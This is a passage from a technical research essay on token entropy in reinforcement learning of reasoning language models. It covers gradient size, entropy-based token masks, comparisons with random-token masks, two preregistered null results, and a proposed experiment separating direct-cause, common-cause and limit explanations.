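An uncertain token would produce a larger update than a confident one even if neither had any effect on the answer. The gradient, which sets the size and direction of the update, shows why. Suppose the model drew token w and the response has advantage A. Leaving aside the limits that DAPO places on large changes, the gradient is A(1 − p(w)) for the logit of w and −A p(u) for the logit of every other token u. Squaring these and adding them up gives:

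squared size = A²(1 − 2p(w) + Σ p(u)²)

where the sum now runs over the whole vocabulary. Averaging over the tokens the model might draw, with A fixed, replaces p(w) with Σ p(u)²:

expected squared size = A²(1 − Σ p(u)²)

The table applies this formula to several distributions with an advantage of 1.

| Probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Expected squared size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
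| 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| 0.98 / 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.9999 / 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0002 |
| 0.90, with 32 tokens sharing 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| 0.894 / 0.106 | 0.34 | 0.19 |

The expected squared size of the gradient is at most A² times the entropy in nats, where A is the advantage, because −ln p is at least 1 − p. Qwen3-8B's entropy is below 0.01 at half of positions, so with an advantage of 1, the expected squared size is also below 0.01 there. Masking tokens by entropy therefore partly masks them by gradient size, and training only on the least uncertain tokens removes most of the signal whether or not those tokens matter.

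The squared size also varies widely between draws. At the 98/2 position, it is 0.0008 for the likely token and 1.92 for the other, and the rare draw accounts for 98% of the average. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) cites a related finding by Yang and colleagues that low-probability tokens, which are often at high-entropy positions, dominate the updates in reinforcement learning. An entropy mask discards the large updates that come from rare draws at confident positions.

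#### Large updates and useful ones

A large gradient doesn't have to teach the model anything. With a fixed advantage, the gradients for the different draws cancel out on average. They produce a consistent push only if some tokens tend to lead to better results than others. For two candidates with probabilities p and 1 − p and outcome values a and b, the average push on the logit of the first, before the division by the standard deviation, is:

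p(1 − p)(a − b)

The real fork from the earlier worked cases has a 50/50 split and outcome values of 0.9 and 0.3, which give a push of 0.15. With the same outcome values, the 98/2 position gives 0.012, about a thirteenth as much. Two equally likely synonyms give a push of zero. Their individual gradients only add noise, even though they are as large as those at the fork.

The direct-cause explanation is therefore partly right about training importance. Greater uncertainty strengthens the push, but it cannot create one where the outcome values are equal. The formula also describes only the effect on the logits. The effect on the weights depends on the rest of the network, and a change that helps at one position can hurt at another.

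### Random tokens as a comparison

If a random fifth of the tokens worked as well as the most uncertain fifth, the 80/20 result would be weak evidence that uncertainty matters. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on Qwen3-8B-Base with DAPO. In a first, smaller experiment, training on a random 20% of tokens reached 42.6% accuracy, while training on all tokens reached 43.6%.

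They mainly studied attention entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier positions when it produces a token. It differs from token entropy, and the correlation between the two was only −0.19 across 97,995 tokens. The next table shows accuracy in their larger experiment, where every mask kept 20% of the tokens.

| Tokens updated | AIME | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH | Average |
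|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.8% | 34.2% | 25.7% | 71.8% | 34.4% |
| Random | 8.1% | 32.8% | 22.9% | 70.9% | 33.7% |
| Highest token entropy | 1.8% | 33.7% | 27.5% | 74.4% | 34.4% |
| Lowest attention entropy | 5.6% | 30.5% | 24.4% | 66.4% | 31.7% |
| Highest attention entropy | 4.6% | 20.2% | 16.8% | 46.8% | 22.1% |

Training on random tokens gave nearly the same average result as training on uncertain ones, and the difference is within the variation across repeated runs. A random sample works because its average gradient points in the same direction as the gradient over all tokens, and much of the noise averages out over thousands of responses. So training on a random fifth of the tokens can nearly match training on all of them.

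This weakens the 8B result but doesn't explain the gains at 14B and 32B, where training with the mask beat training on all tokens. Wang and colleagues compared entropy ranges with each other, so their results don't show whether training on a random fifth of tokens would have helped the larger models too.

The two studies also disagree about AIME. Training only on uncertain tokens gave the worst AIME results in the experiment by Li, Wu and colleagues, but Wang and colleagues found it slightly better than training on all tokens. The set-ups differ in ways that could matter. Li, Wu and colleagues limited responses to 8,192 tokens, while Wang and colleagues allowed 20,480. The fully trained 8B model in the study by Wang and colleagues also scored far higher on AIME (33.3% on the 2024 problems). With a baseline of 5.8%, a four-point drop means one fewer correct answer per 25 problems.

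Attention entropy produced a sharper split than token entropy. Training on tokens with widely spread attention collapsed in five of eight runs, often into very short responses, while the other three runs averaged 35.8%, slightly above full training. Something other than uncertainty about the next token separates these tokens from the rest.

Training on low-entropy tokens failed again when Li, Wu and colleagues used only the least uncertain 20%. Accuracy stayed near zero on most tests, and the responses shrank to almost nothing. Tiny gradients would explain the lack of learning. They may also explain the shrinking responses, because AdamW, the optimizer in these runs, rescales gradients by their recent size, so even a very weak and noisy signal can move the weights.

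### Matching gradient size and word class

A random mask shows whether selection helps, but not which property of the selected tokens is responsible. To separate uncertainty from gradient size, an experimenter could compare tokens that have the same expected gradient size but differ in uncertainty. The last two distributions in the gradient table are an example. Both have an expected squared size of 0.19, but only the first is near the cutoff for the most uncertain fifth in Qwen3-8B. If training on positions like the first worked no better than training on those like the second, gradient size would be the better explanation.

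The closest existing test selects tokens by how much they contribute to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Li, Wu and colleagues found that training on the 20% of tokens with the largest contributions produced steady improvement, while training on the 20% with the smallest produced almost none. This resembles the result for token entropy, but loss is a poor measure of gradient size. In DAPO's formula, a token's loss is its advantage multiplied by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model sampled it. Before the first update this ratio is 1, so all tokens in a response have the same loss even if their gradients differ.

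Word class needs a similar control. Papamichalis and Ruane found that connectives and formatting drive up to 41% of the high-entropy positions in some models, so an entropy mask also selects for kinds of word. A fair comparison would keep the same number of connectives, digits and other words as the entropy mask, but choose them at random within each class. Li, Wu and colleagues list a mask matched on token type among their controls, but they meant it to test attention entropy, and their control analysis concentrates on position, token entropy and loss.

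Selecting uncertain tokens may also shift training towards making failed responses less likely. In *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026), about a quarter of training tokens had high entropy, and tokens from failed responses were more concentrated in that range than tokens from successful ones. At low entropy, the two distributions were almost identical. A random mask that kept the same proportions of tokens from failed and successful responses as the uncertainty mask would test for this effect.

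*Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* keeps low-entropy tokens in training instead of masking them. It applies different constraints to them than to high-entropy tokens, on the view that low-entropy tokens carry factual knowledge the model should preserve.

### Two preregistered null results

A mask changes which tokens the model learns from, but it doesn't set how uncertain the model is. An entropy bonus changes uncertainty more directly, by rewarding the model for keeping its next-token distributions spread out. Papamichalis and Ruane tested such bonuses in one of two preregistered training experiments, both of which gave null results.

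The first experiment tested whether the fall in entropy during GRPO comes from connectives or from content. Across six runs on two versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, entropy fell by an average of only 0.05 ± 0.03 nats, so there was almost no fall to attribute to either.

The second compared training with no bonus, a bonus for total entropy, and a bonus for entropy among content tokens only. The table shows the final entropy and the share of problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts.

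| Bonus | Final entropy (nats) | Solved within eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.580 | 39.6% ± 5.1 |
| Total entropy | 0.610 | 43.2% ± 8.1 |
| Content entropy | 0.655 | 38.0% ± 4.5 |

No two conditions differed significantly, but the test could have detected only a very large effect, so uncertainty may still affect learning. If the ranges are standard errors, the difference between the first two rows has a standard error of almost ten points. The bonuses also raised entropy by less than 0.08 nats.

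The models were also too weak to learn much. In the first experiment, they solved between 3% and 9% of problems on a single attempt. If every problem had a 3% chance of success, all eight responses in a group would fail 78% of the time. At 9%, they would all fail 47% of the time. Both figures would be higher if some problems were much harder than others. When all eight fail, every response has zero advantage, so the reward provides no learning signal whichever tokens the mask keeps.

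Neither experiment used a mask, so the null results don't contradict the 80/20 result. Papamichalis and Ruane say they have not yet run a decisive test, which would need at least five runs per condition and models that solve more than 30% of problems on one attempt.

### What training importance says about a response in progress

The update comes after the model has finished a response, so it cannot have affected that answer, but the formula for the average push still links training to outcomes. If the model learns something useful from a group of tokens, at least some of those tokens must be at positions where the candidates had different outcome values. The success of the 20% mask is indirect evidence that some uncertain positions are real forks. It doesn't show which positions are forks or that forks are common, because the mask could work even if most of the selected positions were choices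 between synonyms and added only noise.

The reverse inference is less safe because some very important tokens, such as the 408 in the earlier multiplication example, are nearly certain and so provide almost no training signal.

The same problem appears in Li, Wu and colleagues' test of position within whole responses. When they trained a model on only the first fifth of each response, it learned almost nothing. Training on only the last fifth worked better but still fell well short of full training. The poor result from the first fifth doesn't show that openings are unimportant, because the opening of a solution often contains the choice of method, which can decide everything that follows.

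The tokens that matter for training can also change as training proceeds. If one option at an uncertain token is better and the model learns to prefer it, both the entropy and the push there should fall. But in responses from the trained 14B model, Wang and colleagues found that 87% of the positions in the most uncertain fifth were also in the most uncertain fifth for the model before training, and entropy had tended to rise most where it was already high. At most of these positions, training had probably not settled a choice between a better and a worse option.

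## An experiment that could separate the explanations

No published study seems to have tested the direct-cause, common-cause and limit explanations against each other, but existing methods cover most of what such a study would need. The design proposed below combines them. Researchers would first measure outcome values at positions across the whole entropy range. They would then use four manipulations, A to D, to change uncertainty and consequences separately.

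### Choosing positions and candidate tokens

*From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides much of the procedure. It estimates the outcome values of competing tokens at 500 positions in solutions by Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. It uses only problems that the model had solved in two to six of eight attempts, because a token can make little difference when success or failure is almost certain. It takes one position per problem and excludes the first and last 100 tokens of the reasoning.

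Their main sample came almost entirely from the most uncertain 5% of positions, and a second sample came from the next 10%. The proposed study also needs confident positions. In a simple random sample, about half the positions would have an entropy below 0.01, so researchers should take 100 positions from each of four entropy bands, or 400 in total.

The choice of candidate tokens also has to change. Yang and colleagues tested every token with a probability of at least 1%, but if the leading token has a probability of 99.5%, no other token can qualify. At every position, the proposed study would instead test the most likely token, the runner-up, and an unlikely token drawn at random from the next twenty. Researchers would exclude fragments that break a word or make the sentence ungrammatical.

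### Estimating the outcome values

Researchers would run 200 rollouts from each candidate token. They can't yet replace these rollouts with an estimate that takes less compute. Yang and colleagues trained predictors on the model's internal states, and the best one scored 58.7% at ranking two candidates by outcome value, where chance is 50%. The model's own probabilities scored 50.9%, so at very uncertain positions they barely helped predict which token was better.

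The differences between candidates are probably small at most positions. Yang and colleagues found an average gap of 7.3 percentage points between the best and worst candidate, using 128 rollouts for each. But sampling noise alone would produce an average gap of about 10 points among five candidates that all had a true success rate of 50%, and about 6 points if that rate were 90%. Their simulations show that noise can't explain all of the variation, so some differences are real, but the typical difference is likely to be well below 7 points.

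Noise also inflates the squared gap, (a − b)², which determines the outcome variance. To avoid this, researchers can split the 200 rollouts into two halves, measure the gap in each half and multiply the two results. The noise in the two halves is independent, so the product equals the true squared gap on average.

### Comparing positions before matching them

The first comparison needs no manipulation. Researchers check whether the value spread is larger at uncertain positions than at confident ones with the same word class, a similar place in the sentence and the solution, and a similar average chance of success. For example, they might compare an uncertain "thus" with a confident "thus" when both open a sentence and the model succeeds about 60% of the time.

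Researchers should match positions on value spread only after this stage, because matching earlier would remove the difference they are looking for. Matching afterwards lets them run the manipulations on uncertain and confident positions with similar consequences.

Testing the common-cause explanation also requires labeling the kind of decision at each position, such as a choice of method, a choice of wording or no real choice. Raters would assign the labels from the text, without seeing the entropy or the outcomes.

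### Manipulations A and B: moving probability between tokens

Manipulation A moves probability between tokens with equal outcome values, and manipulation B moves the same amount between tokens with unequal outcome values. Suppose X and Y both have an outcome value of 0.9, Z has 0.3, and Y and Z start with the same probability. Moving 0.40 of probability from X to Y (manipulation A) then changes the entropy by the same amount as moving 0.40 from X to Z (manipulation B).

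| Distribution | X | Y | Z | Entropy (bits) | Average success | Outcome variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.017 |
| After A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 1.23 | 0.87 | 0.017 |
| After B | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 1.23 | 0.63 | 0.089 |

Entropy more than doubles in both cases, but outcome variance rises only in B. Forcing Z in place of X lowers the chance of success by 60 percentage points in every row.

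Researchers would make these changes by setting the probabilities in the sampler. Temperature can't make them because it treats tokens with equal logits alike. Setting the probabilities affects later text only through the token drawn, so researchers can calculate the results by reweighting the rollouts they already have.

That convenience also limits what we can learn from A and B. If researchers have measured the outcome values correctly, the formula for the variance guarantees the pattern in the table. Nobody knows how often real positions resemble A and how often they resemble B. Positions like A may be common, since *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* attributes most high-entropy tokens to variations in phrasing.

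### Manipulation C: changing the consequences

Manipulation C keeps the distribution as constant as possible and changes the consequences of the choice. Researchers write pairs of problems in which two methods work on one problem but only one works on the other. For x² − 5x + 6 = 0, a model can factor with whole numbers or use the quadratic formula. For x² − 5x + 5 = 0, factoring with whole numbers fails. Researchers keep the pairs in which the model divides its probability between the methods in nearly the same way on both problems.

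The problems in the experiment have to allow a choice of method. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* distinguishes tasks that follow one fixed procedure, such as matching figures in financial reports, from tasks that need a new strategy for each problem, such as varied mathematics problems. Only the second kind is suitable here.

The difference between the two equations may change the model's internal state. A task with software tools avoids this. Suppose the model can look up a number with either of two tools but may make only one call. In one version both tools work, and in the other, one returns an error. The text before the choice is the same in both versions, so the distribution and internal state are too, and only the consequences differ.

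For the written problems, researchers should also record the entropy in the pairs they reject. If the entropy falls when only one method works, the model has probably detected which one works.

### Manipulation D: swapping the internal state

Manipulation D tests the state route through the key-value cache. Researchers replace the internal state at the token just before the position with a state from another solution to the same problem, recorded at the same layer and where the preceding word is the same. They then force the next token, so the swap cannot affect which token appears there.

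Researchers should take donor states from points where the model is uncertain about the method, points where it is equally uncertain but only about the wording, and points where it is confident. For each donor, they force X in some rollouts and Z in others, and measure whether the gap in success between the two has changed. They can't use entropy neurons for this, because those neurons act after the last state that the model stores.

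The strict direct-cause explanation holds the outcome values fixed, but swapping the state can change them. D therefore tests a broader version of the explanation, in which the model's uncertainty itself influences later text.

### What each explanation predicts

In the table, the direct-cause explanation is the claim that entropy itself makes a token matter, whichever tokens share the probability.

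| Test | Importance | Direct-cause | Common-cause | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain compared with confident positions | Sampling | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| | Substitution | No difference | Higher | No difference |
| A: equal values | Sampling | Rises | No change | No change |
| | Substitution | No change | No change | No change |
| B: unequal values | Sampling | Rises as much as in A | Rises | Rises |
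| | Substitution | No change | No change | No change |
| C: new consequences | Sampling | No change | Rises | Rises |
| | Substitution | Rises by design | Rises by design | Rises by design |
| D: new internal state | Sampling | Changes with the donor's uncertainty | Changes only if the donor differs about the method | No change |
| | Substitution | Changes with the donor's uncertainty | Changes only if the donor differs about the method | No change |

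If B raises sampling importance and A does not, entropy itself is not the cause. This outcome is almost certain, for the reason given above. It would still be consistent with a narrower direct-cause explanation in which uncertainty matters only when unequal tokens share the probability. Neither A nor B can separate that explanation from the limit explanation, because both explanations rest on the same formula.

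The common-cause explanation depends mainly on the first comparison. If substitution importance is no higher at uncertain positions, there is no correlation for an open decision to explain. If it is higher even among positions with the same kind of decision, something other than the decision must be responsible. A null result would be less decisive for a well-trained model, which may be confident where it has learned the better method. Researchers should therefore repeat the comparison on the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

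The limit is a theorem, so no result can refute it. But if substitution importance is higher at uncertain positions, the limit is not the whole explanation. C can't separate the limit and common-cause explanations, because both allow importance to depend on the consequences. D could separate them only if donors that differ about the method have an effect and donors that differ about the wording do not.

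### The closest existing experiments

No published study appears to have run A or D in full on reasoning text. *Beyond the Opening* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It tested three small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. These models write much longer solutions when the first word is "Okay" than when it is "First". The effect persisted when the researchers replaced only the first word of an existing solution and kept the next 199 tokens. On GSM8K, changing an opener that tends to produce long solutions to "To" cut the smallest model's remaining reasoning from 1,461 tokens to 419 on average.

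Liu and colleagues then compared the next-token distributions after "First" and "Okay", keeping the rest of the text the same. Where the two distributions differed strongly, the team sampled from the other opener's distribution. This made solutions that began with "First" 3.7 to 7.9 times as long and shortened those that began with "Okay" by 53% to 90%. The experiment resembles A because it changes the sampling distribution without editing the earlier text. However, the swap changed which tokens were favored as well as the entropy, and the team measured its effect on length, not correctness.

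A second intervention, by Liu and colleagues, is closer to D. It prevented the model from attending to the first word at the same sensitive positions, which narrowed the difference in length by 51% to 96%. So the first word influences the rest of the solution partly through the model's direct access to it, not only through the text that follows. The experiment did not vary uncertainty.

Yang and colleagues ran something like A and B without separating equal from unequal tokens. At up to 64 uncertain positions per solution, they made Qwen3-1.7B either take its most likely token, which removes the randomness, or pick evenly among all plausible candidates, which maximizes it. Accuracy was 50.6% with the most likely token and 51.8% with even picking, compared with 50.2% for ordinary sampling. Each difference from ordinary sampling has a margin of error of about four points. The results may be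 similar because most of the uncertainty was between tokens of similar value, or because gains at some positions cancelled losses at others.

For D, Zur and colleagues' steering experiments changed internal states token by token but did not control how uncertain the model was. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) took states from a written chain of thought and inserted them into a run where the model had to answer immediately. The prompt stayed the same and decoding was greedy, so any change in the answer came from the inserted state. The paper tested whether a state led to the correct answer but did not test whether it came from a point where the model was uncertain.

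### Controls

Researchers should run every manipulation at randomly chosen positions as well as at the matched ones. They also have to change the distribution by the same amount everywhere, preferably measured by how much probability moves (0.40 in the example above). *Less is More* (2025) applies a method that adjusts the logits, and finds that it mostly alters predictions at uncertain tokens and leaves confident ones almost untouched. Making the same logit adjustment everywhere would therefore make uncertain positions look more responsive even if all positions were equally consequential.

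Liu and colleagues compared their sensitive positions with a control that used every third position. The sensitive positions had more effect, though there were fewer of them. But the most sensitive tenth of positions accounted for 69% to 82% of the total difference between the distributions, while a regular third would contain only about a third of it. The control therefore changed the distributions much less, so the stronger effect may reflect the size of the change as well as its location.

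D needs sham patches, which go through the same procedure without the change of interest. The simplest puts a state back where it came from, which should leave the results unchanged. Another inserts a random state of the same size. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) uses a graded version, with inserted states ranging from the original to completely random. A third replaces only the output of the last layer, which isn't used in computing later tokens' states. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports no effect from such a patch, as expected.

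All branches should start from the same text. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) adds a short cue to a partial solution and subtracts the result for the same solution without the cue, so differences between solutions cannot affect the comparison.

### Separate rollouts and preregistered measures

For A and B, researchers should use the first 200 rollouts only to select pairs of tokens with equal or unequal values, and then measure the effects with new rollouts.

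Showing that two tokens have equal value takes far more data than showing that they differ. With 200 rollouts each and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between their success rates is almost ten percentage points. Even if the two tokens were exactly equal, researchers would need about 1,700 rollouts per token for an 80% chance of confirming that they differ by less than five points. Researchers should therefore test equality on average over many pairs. For each pair, they can split the rollouts into two halves, estimate the difference from each half, and multiply the two estimates. Averaging these products keeps positive and negative differences from canceling across pairs.

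Before the fresh rollouts begin, the experimenters should publish the entropy bands, the matching rules, the largest difference that counts as equal, and the three main measures. The measures are the relationship between entropy and the squared value gap, the difference in outcome variance between A and B, and the change in the value gap for each kind of donor in D. Otherwise, they could easily find some combination of model, layer and definition that favors one explanation.

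### The budget

The main cost is the rollouts. This table assumes that each one generates 1,000 more tokens.

| Part | Calculation | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome values | 400 positions × 3 tokens × 200 rollouts × 1,000 | 240 million |
| Fresh rollouts for A and B | 100 positions × 3 tokens × 200 rollouts × 1,000 | 60 million |
| C | 100 pairs × 2 versions × 2 tokens × 200 rollouts × 1,000 | 80 million |
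| D | 100 positions × 2 tokens × 5 states × 200 rollouts × 1,000 | 200 million |
| Total | | 580 million |

The five states in D are the three kinds of donor, the original state and a random one.

The assumed length suits easy problems. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, solutions with long openers had 1,000 to 1,500 tokens left on GSM8K after the first 200, but about 2,800 to 3,300 on MATH-500. Tripling the length would raise the total to 1.74 billion tokens, close to the 1.77 billion that Bigelow and colleagues generated for *Forking Fast*. The study therefore needs a lot of compute but is feasible for small models. Researchers could pilot it with less compute on the token-level rollouts that Ko and colleagues have released, although most of these follow tokens the model wrote rather than the alternatives.

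The main comparison should have enough data to detect small differences. Suppose two candidates have success rates near 50% that differ by five percentage points at each of 200 uncertain positions and don't differ at 200 confident ones. The difference in the average squared gap would be about four times its standard error. If only a tenth of the uncertain positions had such gaps, 400 positions would be too few.

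### Threats to validity

Forcing a token can produce text that the model would not have written. In *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues found that such edits had small and unstable effects on a model's decisions compared with resampling. The problem depends on the token's probability. Forcing a token with a probability of 2% gives text that ordinary sampling would produce about once in 50 draws. At 0.001%, the result may reflect how the model handles strange text more than the token's importance. Researchers should report the effects separately for likely and unlikely tokens. To change a whole sentence, they can resample until the model writes a suitable one itself.

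The model may also correct the change later, so researchers should measure the effect on both the next step and the answer, and record whether the model corrected itself. They should keep the corrected solutions in the analysis, because the model's ability to recover is part of the token's effect on the answer.

The same decision can come up again later, and both branches may then end up using the same method. One remedy is the repeated resampling that Macar and colleagues use. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* instead bans certain expressions during the continuation. A ban can distort the text, so it should apply to both branches.

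A patch can change much more than the model's uncertainty. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) warns that replacing a whole state may transfer its meaning, the stage of the calculation and other context all at once. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), inserting states from correct solutions into wrong ones made the output incoherent and reduced accuracy to zero.

Changing only one component of the state is safer, but the choice of component matters. In *Computation, Not Memory*, a predictor trained on a model's internal states could identify a fact from them almost perfectly, but patching the component the predictor used had almost no effect. Patching the average difference between two groups of states had nearly the full effect. For D, researchers should therefore patch the average difference between uncertain and confident states, not a component chosen because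 it predicts entropy well. They should also check that the patch doesn't change the model's preferred method when the donor is uncertain only about wording.

### When the intervention changes the mechanism

*Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) raises a more general problem, which is that a model may ignore a change to its written working. The researchers had gpt-oss-20b add pairs of three-digit numbers step by step, changed a digit in the working, and checked whether the next step used the changed number. On average, it did so only 39.3% of the time. Even when the model only had to copy the final sum, it gave the original answer about half the time.

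When Kang and colleagues let the model continue freely and examined 60 of the results, it explicitly corrected the error in 73.3% of them and carried it through to the answer in only 3.3%. Because the model often detected the change, its behavior afterwards may not show how it uses unaltered steps, or that it barely uses its written steps at all.

They tested this by controlling attention, which determines how much the model draws on each earlier token. For one step of the addition, they recorded attention patterns from 20 other problems with no altered digits and imposed them on the altered problems. The model then used the changed number 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when its attention was free to adjust. With patterns recorded from altered problems, it used the number 14.7% of the time, so imposing a fixed pattern does not by itself explain the increase. The model seems to rely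 heavily on the number normally and to use it less when it looks wrong.

Replacement experiments can therefore underestimate how much a model depends on a token. This bias could vary with entropy. At a confident position, any replacement is likely to look wrong, so the model may compensate more than it does at an uncertain position, where several tokens are plausible. Confident tokens would then seem less important than they are, which would create a false correlation between uncertainty and substitution importance.

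A and B largely avoid the problem as long as they use tokens that the model might plausibly have drawn. The comparison with confident positions and the patches in D are more vulnerable to it. For these, researchers could repeat some of the tests with attention patterns from unaltered runs. If the correlation between entropy and substitution importance then disappears, compensation is a likely cause. However, imposing attention patterns is itself an intervention, and Kang and colleagues' method needs solutions that share the same format word for word. This is easy to arrange for addition but not for long, varied reasoning, so researchers may have to limit the check there to the sentence that contains the replaced token.
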